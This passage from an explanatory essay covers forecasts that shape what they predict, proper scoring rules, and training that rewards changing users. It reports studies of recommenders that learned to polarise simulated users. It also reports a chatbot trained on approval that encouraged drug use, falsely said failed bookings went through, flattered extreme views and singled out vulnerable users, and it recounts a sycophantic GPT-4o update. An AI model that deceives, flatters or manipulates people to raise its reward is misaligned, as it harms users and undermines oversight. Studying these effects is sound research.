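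Whether steering people reduces a forecaster's error also depends on how they respond. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Customers in a bank run and drivers who queue for petrol are trackers. Drivers choosing a route are hermits, because they avoid roads where they expect a jam. If a forecast of p makes the chance of a jam 0.9 − 0.8p, the accurate forecast is again 50%, but the squared error is now 0.25 + 2.6(p − 0.5)². The accurate forecast therefore has the lowest error, and forecasting 0% or 100% has a much higher one.

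Some forecasts are made to help people prevent what they predict, and an accuracy score would penalise them when they succeed. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting an illness in time to prevent it. If a hospital forecasts an 80% risk for a group of patients, then treats them and cuts the rate to 20%, the forecast's expected squared error is 0.52. If the hospital had left them untreated, the error would have been 0.16. Similarly, a 2014 projection of up to 1.4 million Ebola cases turned out to be a gross overestimate, but it later got some of the credit for the international response.

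### Why proper scoring rules fail

A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting what she believes. Squared error and log loss are strictly proper when her report can't affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies the case where it can. A forecast is a fixed point if it still matches the forecaster's beliefs after she has made it, and the paper shows that the report with the best expected score is generally not a fixed point.

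The petrol table shows why. A forecaster with influence can accept a small penalty (0.01 in the table) for misjudging the event's chance in exchange for a large drop in uncertainty.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper rule avoids the problem. Take any fixed point p* that leaves every outcome possible, and suppose that publishing p gives the event a chance of

(1 − α)p + αp*

With α = 0.2 and p* = 0.5, this is the petrol formula. If α were zero, every forecast would come true, and the forecaster would get the best score by forecasting a certainty. If α is very small but not zero, only p* comes true, but the scores barely change, so some other forecast still scores better than p*.

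For events with two outcomes, a designer can get close to honesty if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. Oesterheld and colleagues show that some scoring rules bring the best report as near to a fixed point as the designer likes. One rule that works for the petrol forecast pays

- e^(kp) × (1/k + 1 − p) if there is a shortage
- e^(kp) × (1/k − p) if there is none

where k is a positive number that the designer chooses. The best report is then 0.5 + 4/k, or 54% when k is 100. The rule works because a large k makes misjudging the chance much more costly than any gain from moving it. But the stakes become absurd. With k at 100, the payments and penalties for a 90% forecast are more than 10³³ times as large as those for a 10% forecast, so it would be hard to pay a person or train a model this way. Chan, in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper rules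 can reward experts for manipulating the world, and constructs a simple class of rules for two outcomes that avoids it.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that no rule can give the same guarantee when there are more than two possible outcomes. Many forecasts have more than two, including a language model's prediction of the next word.

An honest forecaster can still influence the outcome if more than one forecast would come true. Suppose drivers ignore forecasts of a shortage below 40%, which leaves its chance at 5%, and panic at forecasts above 60%, which raises its chance to 95%. Between 40% and 60%, the chance rises steadily with the forecast. Forecasts of 5%, 50% and 95% are then fixed points, meaning that each would be accurate once announced. The expected squared error is 0.25 for the 50% forecast and 0.0475 for the other two, so a forecaster could report honestly and still gain by choosing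 5% or 95%. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an incentive to bring about lower-entropy fixed points as undesirable, even when the predictions are approximately accurate.

Another approach is to ask for forecasts that stay correct however the audience reacts. The agency could announce the chance of a shortage if drivers rush to fill up, and the chance if they don't. Publishing these numbers may affect whether drivers rush, but not whether either number is correct. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show that conditioning on the right facts guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but that ordinary proper scoring rules still fail to give forecasters an incentive to report it.

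The petrol example suggests one reason. Say the true chance of a shortage is 90% with a rush and 50% without. An honest forecast has an expected error of 0.09 if drivers rush and 0.25 if they don't, so the agency would prefer a rush. It could cause one by falsely announcing that a shortage is almost certain either way. Once drivers rush, nobody can check what would have happened without a rush, so the false forecast for that case doesn't hurt the agency's score. Some proposals try to remove the reward for influence by scoring only forecasts that nobody saw, or by making forecasters compete with each other.

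### Would ordinary training find these forecasts?

All of this concerns which forecasts would score best. A human forecaster might work out how to exploit the rules within a week of reading Demski's story, but a machine-learning system has to be trained to do so. In a reply to the story, *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John_Maxwell (2019) argued that ordinary training wouldn't do this, because supervised learning fits a model to past outcomes, which its next prediction can't have affected.

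He compares this with a stock analyst who thinks a company is overvalued. Before publishing, she realises that her column will make investors sell, which would make her claim wrong by the time anyone checks. So she looks for a column that will still be true after people have read it. A system that simply maps inputs to predictions doesn't take this extra step. He calls such a system "dualist" because it treats data about itself like any other data.

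The commenter evhub replied that training favours simple models. If a model's data include enough about itself, it would be simpler to use the same machinery to make predictions and to predict the predictor, which would in effect let the model identify which predictor it was. John_Maxwell was unconvinced, and compared this to expecting a file-compression program to be unusually good at compressing its own source code. The dispute matters more if a system deliberately picks forecasts for their effects, since it would have to recognise its own influence, than if training does the picking.

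Lukas Finnveden made that point by distinguishing offline from online learning. He agreed that the model will probably stay dualist if the developers collect the data beforehand. But if they have it predict the future and then adjust it according to what happens, its predictions affect the data that determine its score. John_Maxwell answered that this is closer to reinforcement learning and not the design he meant. Finnveden replied that developers might set up such a system while believing they were doing ordinary supervised learning.

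Finnveden added the important qualification that gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates each adjustment as though the data would stay the same. When the petrol forecast is 60%, shortages occur in 58% of weeks, so gradient descent lowers the forecast towards 58%, and repeated adjustments bring it to 50%. Trial and error, which tries forecasts and keeps what works, instead moves from 60% to 70%, because the error falls from 0.244 to 0.226, and continues towards 100%. Both methods learn online from the same town, but only trial and error selects for steering. Finnveden expected it to find forecasts that come true, which isn't quite right in this case, since a forecast of 100% leads to shortages only 90% of the time.

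The objection is therefore strong against a model trained once on old data and has some force against frequent retraining. However, people can become more predictable even if training never selects for it. Demski, in the comments, described a person who keeps asking the machine what she will do and often does what it predicts. The machine learns from her slightly more regular behaviour, and its predictions become better suggestions, which make her behaviour more regular still. He attributed the optimisation to the person and the machine together, since neither alone optimises for this result.

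Vanessa Kosoy gave a mathematical version. A predictor announces either A or B, choosing at random in proportion to how often it expects each. Whenever it announces B, B happens. When it announces A, A happens 99% of the time and B the other 1%. If it announces B with frequency f, then B occurs with frequency

f + 0.01(1 − f)

which is slightly more than f. The predictor raises its estimate, announces B more often, and eventually announces nothing else. All uncertainty has gone, although the predictor assumes throughout that it has no influence.

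This result is fragile. If announcements of B also failed 1% of the time, the same predictor would settle on announcing A and B equally often. Its announcements would still come true 99% of the time, much like those of the app that tossed a coin and persuaded the commuter to follow it. This kind of feedback can make behaviour regular, but it doesn't consistently favour whatever would lower the error most. In the petrol example, it led to the least predictable outcome available.

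### Language models and the open loop

A language model learns by predicting text, and people then publish text it has written. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, a forum post based mostly on Jan Kulveit's ideas, argues that this makes the model resemble an active-inference system, which acts on the world as well as updating its beliefs. The post counts the model's outputs as actions because they end up on web pages, people carry out the plans it suggests, and students pick up its way of explaining things.

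The missing part is perception of the results. When the post appeared, developers trained these models only from time to time, on old data, so a model had little chance to observe what its own outputs had done. The post calls this an open loop and lists ways to close it:

- continuous training on live data
- fine-tuning
- internet access or some other fast memory
- greater similarity between successive models, so that a new one can recognise its predecessor's text as its own

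In the post's main example, a model finds a very good way to explain a formula. Many people learn the explanation from it and repeat it in papers and blogs. When developers train the next model on that text, they reinforce whatever computation produces the explanation. The model's expectations have then made the world match them more closely, and the post stresses that this requires no goals or intentions. The post expresses moderate confidence that this feedback loop will occur and calls its account of the consequences speculative.

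The example is plausible, but the selection in it is weaker than it seems. The next training run rewards a computation for how well it predicts the explanation, whether the model or a human teacher made the explanation popular. So this is retraining, like the agency's weekly refits, and it could make text more regular, less regular or neither. It would count as steering only if training compared the text that different computations had caused and kept the computations that caused the most predictable text.

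By 2026, several of the channels on the list were open. Companies gave models live access to the web, ran them as agents that act over many steps, and trained new models on web text that older models had partly written. With web access, a model's input can include the effects of earlier outputs, but its parameters don't change unless a later training run uses that input. Model-written text does reach later training, but slowly and mixed with human writing. To learn how much this matters, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one on text that includes a predecessor's output and one on text without it, and compare how predictable the writing of each model's users becomes.

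Agents come closest to completing this feedback loop, because developers often train them with reinforcement learning on the results of their own actions. But the score usually measures whether the agent completed a task or whether people approved of its answer. An agent trained this way could learn to influence people if that raised its score, whether or not the influence made them easier to predict.

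## Training that rewards changing the user

Developers score recommendation systems on clicks, and chatbots partly on users' ratings. A system can often raise either number by changing the user instead of serving her better. Whether it learns to do so depends on the training method as well as the score, because some methods never lead the system to this strategy.

### A diagram of the incentive

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, find influence incentives by drawing what causes what. Their example is a system that chooses posts for a user and earns a point for every click. The designers want posts that suit her interests, and they don't want polarising posts that lead her to click "more predictably". The posts can affect the score in two ways:

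posts → clicks → score

posts → her opinions → clicks → score

Everitt and colleagues call an influence incentive an *instrumental control incentive* and define it with a thought experiment. The policy that earns the most clicks shows the same posts as before, but the user's opinions are replaced with those she would have had after seeing different posts. If the expected number of clicks changes, the system has an incentive to control her opinions. Suppose she clicks on six of the next ten posts after an angry post and on four after a calm one. The best policy shows the angry post. Giving her the opinions that the calm post would have produced, with everything else unchanged, cuts her clicks from six to four, so the system has an incentive to control her opinions.

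They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the system's decision, through her opinions, to the score. A path doesn't guarantee an incentive or show how large it would be. If angry and calm users click equally often, for example, the system gains nothing from making her angry, even though the path is there. A system can also change her opinions without any incentive to do so, as a side effect of posts it chose for other reasons.

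The analysis depends on drawing the arrows correctly. Everitt and colleagues suggest scoring the system on the clicks that a separate model of the user predicts, which removes the path through her changed opinions. *Discovering Agents* (2022) objects that developers usually train such a model on past clicks. If those clicks already reflect how people react to recommendations, the system's behaviour may still depend on how it influences them.

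### What Russell claimed

Stuart Russell claimed in 2019 that a recommender can gain clicks by making its users more predictable, which could explain why changing their opinions might raise its score. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) suggests, for example, that an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so stirring up emotion could raise the click rate.

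Suppose a reader wants either politics or sport each morning, and clicks only if the one story her news app shows her is on the right subject. If she wants each half the time and the app has no other information to go on, it gets a click on 50% of mornings. If the app's stories lead her to want politics on 90% of mornings, it can show politics every day and get a click on 90% of them. Making her more predictable increases clicks here because the app has to predict which subject she wants. Predictability alone isn't enough, since a reader who never clicks is also perfectly predictable.

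This is a claim about an incentive. The further claim that deployed recommenders have made their users more predictable needs evidence about real users. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), including Russell, wrote in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured".

### Two tests of whether training finds the incentive

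Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested which training methods lead a learner to act on an incentive to change its environment. They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would raise the score, and *hidden* from a learner that would not pick up that behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. They ran the tests on two very simple tasks in which an incentive to change the environment is present.

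In the first task, a system predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so the intended answer is to predict zero for each. But if the system predicts more than 0.5 for one particular number, the other number stops varying at the next step. Suppose both have a variance of 1. Predicting zero for both then gives an average total squared error of 2. Predicting just over 0.5 adds 0.25 to the error on one number and removes all the error on the other, for a total of 1.25. So the system can lower its total error by deliberately predicting one number badly, because this makes the other number predictable.

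Gradient descent doesn't find this. As with the petrol forecast, it ignores how its predictions change later data, so it settles near zero.

Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a common way of tuning learning systems. It trains many copies of a system in parallel and, at regular intervals, overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This is a form of *meta-learning*, in which an outer process adjusts or selects the learners. Here the outer process selects copies only by their score, regardless of how they achieved it. A copy that happens to predict more than 0.5 has lower errors afterwards, so the outer process spreads it through the population.

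The second task is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous choice.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now and lowers the next step's reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the agents to count only the current reward, so the intended behaviour is to defect. The task tests whether an agent ignores the future, because an agent that does has no reason to put effort into changing its environment now.

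Systems trained in the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time, but those trained with population-based training often failed, especially when the population was large and copying was frequent.

One cause is that the outer process compares results over a longer period. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer process that maximised total reward over recent steps, agents learned to cooperate only if the total covered more than one step.

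But population-based training also produced cooperation when it copied agents after every step, which needs another explanation. Krueger and colleagues illustrate one with five cooperating agents, one of which switches to defecting. It earns 0.5, so the outer process copies it over another agent. The original defector then earns −0.5, and a step later its copy does too. The remaining cooperators still earn 0, so the outer process begins to copy them over the defectors. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, which makes its current reward higher. Selection based only on current reward therefore favours cooperators.

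*Q-learning*, a standard method that estimates the reward from each action, can make the same mistake without any outer process. If an agent usually repeats its last action, it mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. Cooperation can then look at least as good as defection. Krueger and colleagues started the agent in the cooperative state with an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting, and in 10 of 30 runs it kept cooperating most of the time. Without that kind of start, it always learned to defect. A learner meant to be short-sighted can therefore fail the test, but these runs give little evidence of how often one would.

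Their remedy, *context swapping*, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner gives up reward now to improve its environment, it moves on before it can benefit, and a competitor benefits instead. Context swapping brought the results of both tests close to those of ordinary training. The worst exception was in populations of ten with copying after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

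### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, and a small neural network forecasts which article she will click on and puts one type of article at the top of the page. Users then become more interested in the type at the top, and types of user who like it visit more often. The outer process selected networks for accurate forecasts, so this simulation is the closest of these to the original worry about predictability.

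Population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training across 20 runs of each method. It also shifted users' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left.

A more accurate recommender might change people more just because it keeps showing them the same topic, so Krueger and colleagues compared the two methods at equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, population-based training still produced larger changes, which suggests that it was selecting for the changes themselves. Below 60%, it produced smaller ones. These results held only when the user types started out roughly equal in number and the mix of users changed faster than their interests did.

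Ordinary training changed the users too, because the simulation's rules guarantee it. When Farquhar, Carey and Everitt reran the simulation for *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), even random recommendations caused some drift in users' interests. Training recommenders on scores that gave no credit for changing preferences slowed the drift but didn't stop it. A platform therefore can't conclude from its users' narrowed tastes alone that its recommender had an incentive to narrow them, and removing that incentive doesn't guarantee that tastes won't change.

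Context swapping failed on the news site. The copies of the site start with the same users but diverge, so each swap gives a learner users who need different recommendations. Farquhar and colleagues add that each learner eventually returns to the same site, so swapping weakens the incentive to change users without removing it. In their runs, swapping reduced drift at first by slowing learning, but it later improved accuracy and ended up causing more drift.

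### Preferences that are easier to satisfy

Carroll and colleagues studied recommenders that plan ahead using reinforcement learning. Their simulated users have preferences that lie on a circle, like compass bearings, and most start near 130°. Users gradually adopt preferences that they expect the available content to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues made users' choices less random near 80° and 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement from users in those regions. The long-term recommender pushed users strongly into one region. A short-term recommender, trained only on immediate engagement, pushed them the same way, but less strongly.

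A real platform can't see its users' preferences, so Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network to infer them from behaviour, using 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each. The network estimates a user's current preferences and uses a version of the Boltzmann model to predict a choice from them. Designers can feed the predicted choices back in as if they were real to forecast how preferences would develop under a recommender that hasn't been deployed. The network estimated preferences almost as well as a method that was given the rules governing the simulated users, and it still did well when the choice model was somewhat wrong.

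Designers also need a way to tell which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues choose two *safe shifts* that they are willing to trust and penalise departures from them, which avoids having to define good preferences. One safe shift is no change. The other is "natural" change, which they approximate by how users change when they see random recommendations. The penalised recommender is rewarded for how much a user values an item now, how much she would have valued it with her starting preferences, and how much she would have valued it after natural change. If an item appeals only to her current preferences, the recommender is rewarded for it once instead of three times.

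| Recommender | Value under current preferences (engagement) | Value under starting preferences | Value under natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-term, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-term recommender got the most engagement, but its users gained nothing from what they chose, judged by their starting preferences. The penalty fixed that but cut engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but many companies would consider it a lot. The penalised recommender's sum is also high partly because it was trained to maximise that sum.

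The figures in the table come from recommenders trained on the simulated users themselves. When Carroll and colleagues trained the long-term recommenders using only a neural network's imitation of those users, the penalised one still scored far higher, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. But the network overrated the manipulative recommender. It estimated the value of the table's unpenalised long-term recommender under natural preferences at 2.05, when the true figure was −1.09. A platform that relied on that estimate alone would have concluded that its recommendations suited the preferences its users would have had without its influence.

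The safe shifts are crude, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. A random feed differs from life without a recommender. The penalty also discourages changes that people would welcome, such as coming to love a new kind of music they found through the app.

### A recommender that polarises first

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give a clearer case of a recommender that gives up clicks now to change the user. Their Q-learning system recommends 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Every right-wing post she sees raises her chance of clicking on later left-wing posts, up to 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on research in which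 seeing opposing views on social media made some people more polarised.

The system used roughly the first quarter of the posts to infer which side a user was on. It then showed her mostly posts from the other side, and in the second half showed her posts from her own. It did the same with types of user not included in training. It couldn't polarise centrists, and recommended what they liked. Serving users' existing tastes can't explain this pattern, because partisan users rarely clicked on the posts from the other side.

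Deliberately polarising users earned few extra clicks. A simple strategy that recommended at random for the first ten posts, and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned about as many. The random posts would have polarised some users by chance, so the comparison isn't perfect. Still, training repeatedly converged on deliberate polarisation although a much less manipulative strategy was nearly as good. This suggests that systems can learn to manipulate people even when the gain is small, and that a company could sometimes forbid the tactic without losing many clicks.

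Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a system *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, it behaves differently than it would have after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. The comparison is useful, but the definition is too broad. If cooking videos make people like cooking, a recommender that only follows their tastes will show more cooking videos than it would in the other world, so it would meet the definition even though it hasn't selected anything for its effect on users.

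### Chatbots trained on approval

Language models can have an influence incentive whenever developers train them on users' ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, training made the model more likely to give the kinds of replies that users had liked and less likely to give the kinds they had disliked. The model had already had safety training, and at the start it behaved well in almost all the conversations.

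Within a few rounds it had learned harmful ways to get good ratings:

- When people confided that they were tempted by drugs or violence, it encouraged them.
- When its booking tool failed, it claimed that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.
- When people were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks.
- When people asked political questions, it agreed with them, however extreme their views.

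In the conversations about temptation, Williams and colleagues then changed the simulation so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from background details and encouraged them, while behaving properly with everyone else. In the main experiment the details suggested that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when the details suggested neither. The model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. A company that checked only average behaviour would probably have missed the problem.

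The remedies were unreliable. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data with another language model worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from lying about the booking, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

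No real users took part, but a deployed chatbot has since shown a milder form of this behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said the following month that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The episode is evidence that training on approval can push a model towards pleasing people at their expense. It doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI had changed several things at once, or that the model singled out vulnerable people.

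Neither case shows a system making people more predictable. Approval and predictability can move in opposite directions. If encouragement raises a user's chance of giving a thumbs-up from 20% to 60%, her ratings become harder to forecast, and their entropy rises from 0.72 to 0.97 bits. If the chance then rises to 95%, the entropy falls to 0.29 bits. The second change makes her more predictable only as a side effect of the system achieving its goal, which happens with almost any goal a system pursues successfully. A system scored on forecasting error would do equally well whether she always gave a thumbs-up or always gave a thumbs-down. Studies of flattery therefore support the general point that training leads systems to influence users when doing so is rewarded, but they offer little support for the narrower claim about predictability.

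### Do the simulations show anything about real people?

One objection to all these studies is that their simulated users behave as the designers assumed. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that they built their simulated news site so that it changes its users. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to change users, and Williams and colleagues instructed their simulated users to reward bad behaviour. None of the studies can show how easily a recommender could change a real person, or whether doing so would increase its reward.

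These experiments can test the third premise of the argument about steering, that a training method will find an opportunity that exists. On the same tasks with the same scores, population-based training found the opportunity and ordinary training did not. Williams and colleagues' finding about the 2% is more robust than it may look, because it needs only a few real users to resemble the simulated ones.

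### Short horizons and repeated selection

Another objection is that many recommenders are trained only to get the next click. Carroll and colleagues say that recommenders have traditionally worked this way, although companies have increasingly tried to optimise long-term engagement. Training for the next click should rule out tactics like polarising someone now to get more clicks later, but it offers much less protection when influencing the user raises the reward immediately. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the model had only one or two turns per conversation, which was enough for it to learn to lie and flatter. When they trained it over as many as ten turns, training became unstable and the harm didn't increase much.

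A company's tests can reward a recommender for changing users even if the recommender itself is short-sighted. Companies commonly run A/B tests, in which some users get one version of a system and some get another, and keep whichever version does better. Suppose both versions choose each post only for its chance of an immediate click, but one happens to show more angry posts. The two do equally well for the first week, but after two months the users who saw more angry posts have come to check the app more often. The company keeps that version, although nobody planned to make users angrier. If the company repeats this every few months, its tests play the same role as the outer process in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

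OpenAI's account gives a small example of such a test missing a problem. Users who tried the GPT-4o update in A/B tests seemed to like it, which was part of the case for releasing it, although some expert testers had said it felt slightly off.

The comparison with population-based training has limits. That method produced the most failures when populations were large and copying was frequent. A company that tests two versions every few months selects far more weakly, and chance differences between the groups may be larger than any effect of changing users. The test can favour a version that changes users only if it lasts long enough for the change to affect the results and each user stays with the same version. If the company reassigned everyone at random each day, both versions would benefit about equally from a change in a user, so the test wouldn't favour the version that had caused it.

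The company's choice of metric determines what the tests select for. If it keeps the version that brings the most visits, it may select a system that makes people visit more, and their predictability will matter only where it helps with that. If it keeps the forecasting model that is most accurate on live users, it is selecting for predictable users as well as for good forecasts. A company could check whether a test has changed its users by giving both groups the same version afterwards and seeing whether they still behave differently weeks later.

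## Experiments and field evidence on making people predictable

The simulated recommenders and chatbots changed their users when optimised for clicks, ratings or accurate forecasts. Some researchers have rewarded a system for keeping its partners' behaviour steady, and others have tried to make real people's answers fit a model.

### Rewards for a steady partner

When a volleyball drops between two teammates, one of them can step back to make it clear that the other should take it. If she always does so, her teammate's behaviour settles and she no longer has to guess. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, built this idea into a robot's reward. The robot meets the same partner many times, and the partner may change strategy between meetings. After each meeting, a neural network uses what the robot saw to predict the partner's next strategy,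 z. The robot's reward is

(1 − β) × task reward − β × d(z, previous z)

where d is the distance between the two strategies and β is the weight on stability. In five of the seven tasks, d was simply 1 if the predicted strategy changed and 0 if it stayed the same.

All the partners were simulated and followed fixed rules. In a driving task, a fast car had to pass a slow one. If the fast car moved into the left lane early enough, the slow car would keep right at the next meeting. Otherwise, the slow car would cut into whichever lane the fast car had last used. Only the robot with the stability reward learned to avoid every collision. In another task, the partner described the robot's destination in a code, and chose a new code at random unless the robot came near. By about the 250th meeting, the robot with the stability reward had learned to detour past its partner, which kept the code fixed.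 A robot trained with an earlier method, without the stability reward, found the same detour after about 1,250 meetings but soon stopped taking it because it reduced the robot's task reward.

*Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020), which introduced that earlier method, shows that a system can influence a partner without any reward for steadiness. Two robot arms played air hockey, and one always aimed away from the spot where the other had last blocked. The blocking robot was trained only to do well over many rounds, and it learned to draw shots towards the place it could defend best.

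Wang and colleagues measured how steady the partners became, but their reward, like SMiRL's, penalised change even when it was predictable. In one task, for example, the partner moved to the next of several points around a circle whenever the robot finished inside the circle. In the three-point version, robots told the partner's true strategy did just as well without steadying the partner. Steadying the partner was therefore a substitute for knowing what it would do, and it helped because the strategy was hidden and hard to learn.

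The experiments do not show how people would respond. Each simulated partner followed a rule that let the robot keep the partner's strategy stable, and none could tire of this. Wang and colleagues suggest that stabilising a person's strategy could help a robot learn much faster, but leave how to do so to future work.

### Office workers' electricity use

*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues, 2021) applies surprise minimisation to electricity pricing in an office. The system sets hourly prices for the workers, who respond by moving some of their use to cheaper hours. It is rewarded mainly for lowering the building's energy bill. Arnold and colleagues added SMiRL's reward for familiar states, multiplied by a weight α. They explain that this is equivalent to rewarding the system for minimising "peoples' change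 in energy usage across days".

The office workers were simulated too. With the weight α at 0.12, the system reached its best energy reward after about 50,000 steps, compared with about 110,000 for an ordinary system, and both ended with the same energy reward. A weight of 0.01 made no noticeable difference, and weights of 0.25 or more made the system perform worse than the ordinary one. Each step represents a day, so even the faster system would need about 137 years to learn this way in a real office. Arnold and colleagues were refining the method for a proposed experiment in a real building.

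This study measured predictability directly, by estimating the entropy of energy use over the most recent 100 steps as

H = ½ ln(2πeσ²)

where σ² is the variance. Halving the standard deviation lowers H by ln 2, which is one bit. Entropy was lower throughout with the surprise-minimising reward. It also fell under the ordinary system, which had no reward for steadiness, as one would expect of any system that gets better at reaching its goal. Part of the difference may come from the prices, because simulated workers who respond to prices will use electricity more regularly when the prices themselves are steadier.

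The workers' new routine concentrated their electricity use just before the expensive hours. This saved the building money but would strain the grid if many buildings did it, and the reward didn't account for that strain. Arnold and colleagues attribute the omission to the simulation and say that a better reward could spread the load. That seems right, but it also means that regular behaviour can meet a system's objective and still cause problems for everyone else.

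### Teaching people to answer like the model

An RLHF system has to assume some rule by which people turn what they value into answers. Researchers usually look for a rule that fits people better. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead ran a series of experiments with real people, trying to get them to answer according to the assumed rule.

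Participants first learned a driving game in which the vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then chose the better path from each of several pairs of short paths. The *partial return* rule favours the path that has collected more points so far, while the *regret* rule favours the one that has given up less of the best possible final score. A path that collects two coins but leads away from the destination can therefore be better under partial return and worse under regret.

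The experiments tested three ways of influencing the answers, each against a randomly assigned control group:

- showing participants each path's partial return or regret, without telling them to use it
- training them to calculate one of these numbers and choose by it
- changing the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about "immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making"

The table shows how often people's choices matched the rule that the researchers were promoting.

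| Intervention | People per group | Rule promoted | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 39–43 | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 10 | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
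| | | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing the number worked well for both rules, but the method can't be used in practice because the number has to be calculated from the person's true values. If those values were already known, there would be no need to ask. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present the display as a test of how far people can be influenced.

Training is practical, and its effect carried over to a new game with different scoring for partial return but not for regret. Participants trained on regret found it harder to concentrate and rated themselves worse at the calculation, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue. Rewording the question had a modest effect for partial return and none for regret. In a later version of the game with random events, a question meant to promote a third rule instead moved people's answers significantly towards regret.

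The training and rewording experiments had small samples, and their significance tests compared individual answers. Each person gave up to 50 answers, which are likely to resemble one another, so the evidence is weaker than the reported p-values imply.

The gains in the table also overstate how much more predictable people became. In the first training experiment, the control group matched partial return 53.7% of the time and regret 68.8% of the time. A forecaster free to use whichever rule worked better would have started at 68.8%, so training people on partial return would have raised its accuracy by about 7 percentage points, not 22. Rewording the question may not have made people more predictable at all, since the 65.2% match it produced is below the 69.9% match with regret under the ordinary question.

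### Does conformity reveal what people want?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their values while leaving the values unchanged. That can be legitimate. For example, a doctor who explains that ten on a pain scale means the worst pain imaginable will get more consistent answers without changing anyone's pain.

To test whether the answers had become more informative, the researchers used them to infer the game's scoring and checked whether a vehicle guided by the inferred scoring drove nearly as well as possible. The influenced answers usually led to such driving more often, but conformity and the quality of the inferred scoring did not always rise together. Training people on partial return greatly increased conformity, yet the inferred scoring was poor. The researchers attribute this to a known weakness of the partial return rule, which can't recover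 the scoring unless the comparisons include certain kinds of paths. Training on regret did not increase conformity in the new game, but the system learned the scoring better from those participants than from the control group.

People also followed a rule they only partly accepted. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), those trained in the original game rated their agreement with partial return at 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for regret. Both groups' choices matched their assigned rules about 75% of the time, so a company that looked only at the match rate would not have known that one group had doubts.

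In these experiments, the researchers assigned every participant's goals and could therefore check what the system had inferred. Outside a game, there are no assigned goals to check against. If raters learn to judge a chatbot's answers by a rule that leaves out something they care about, their ratings will become more consistent and the omission will be harder to notice.

### Steering choices with a learned model

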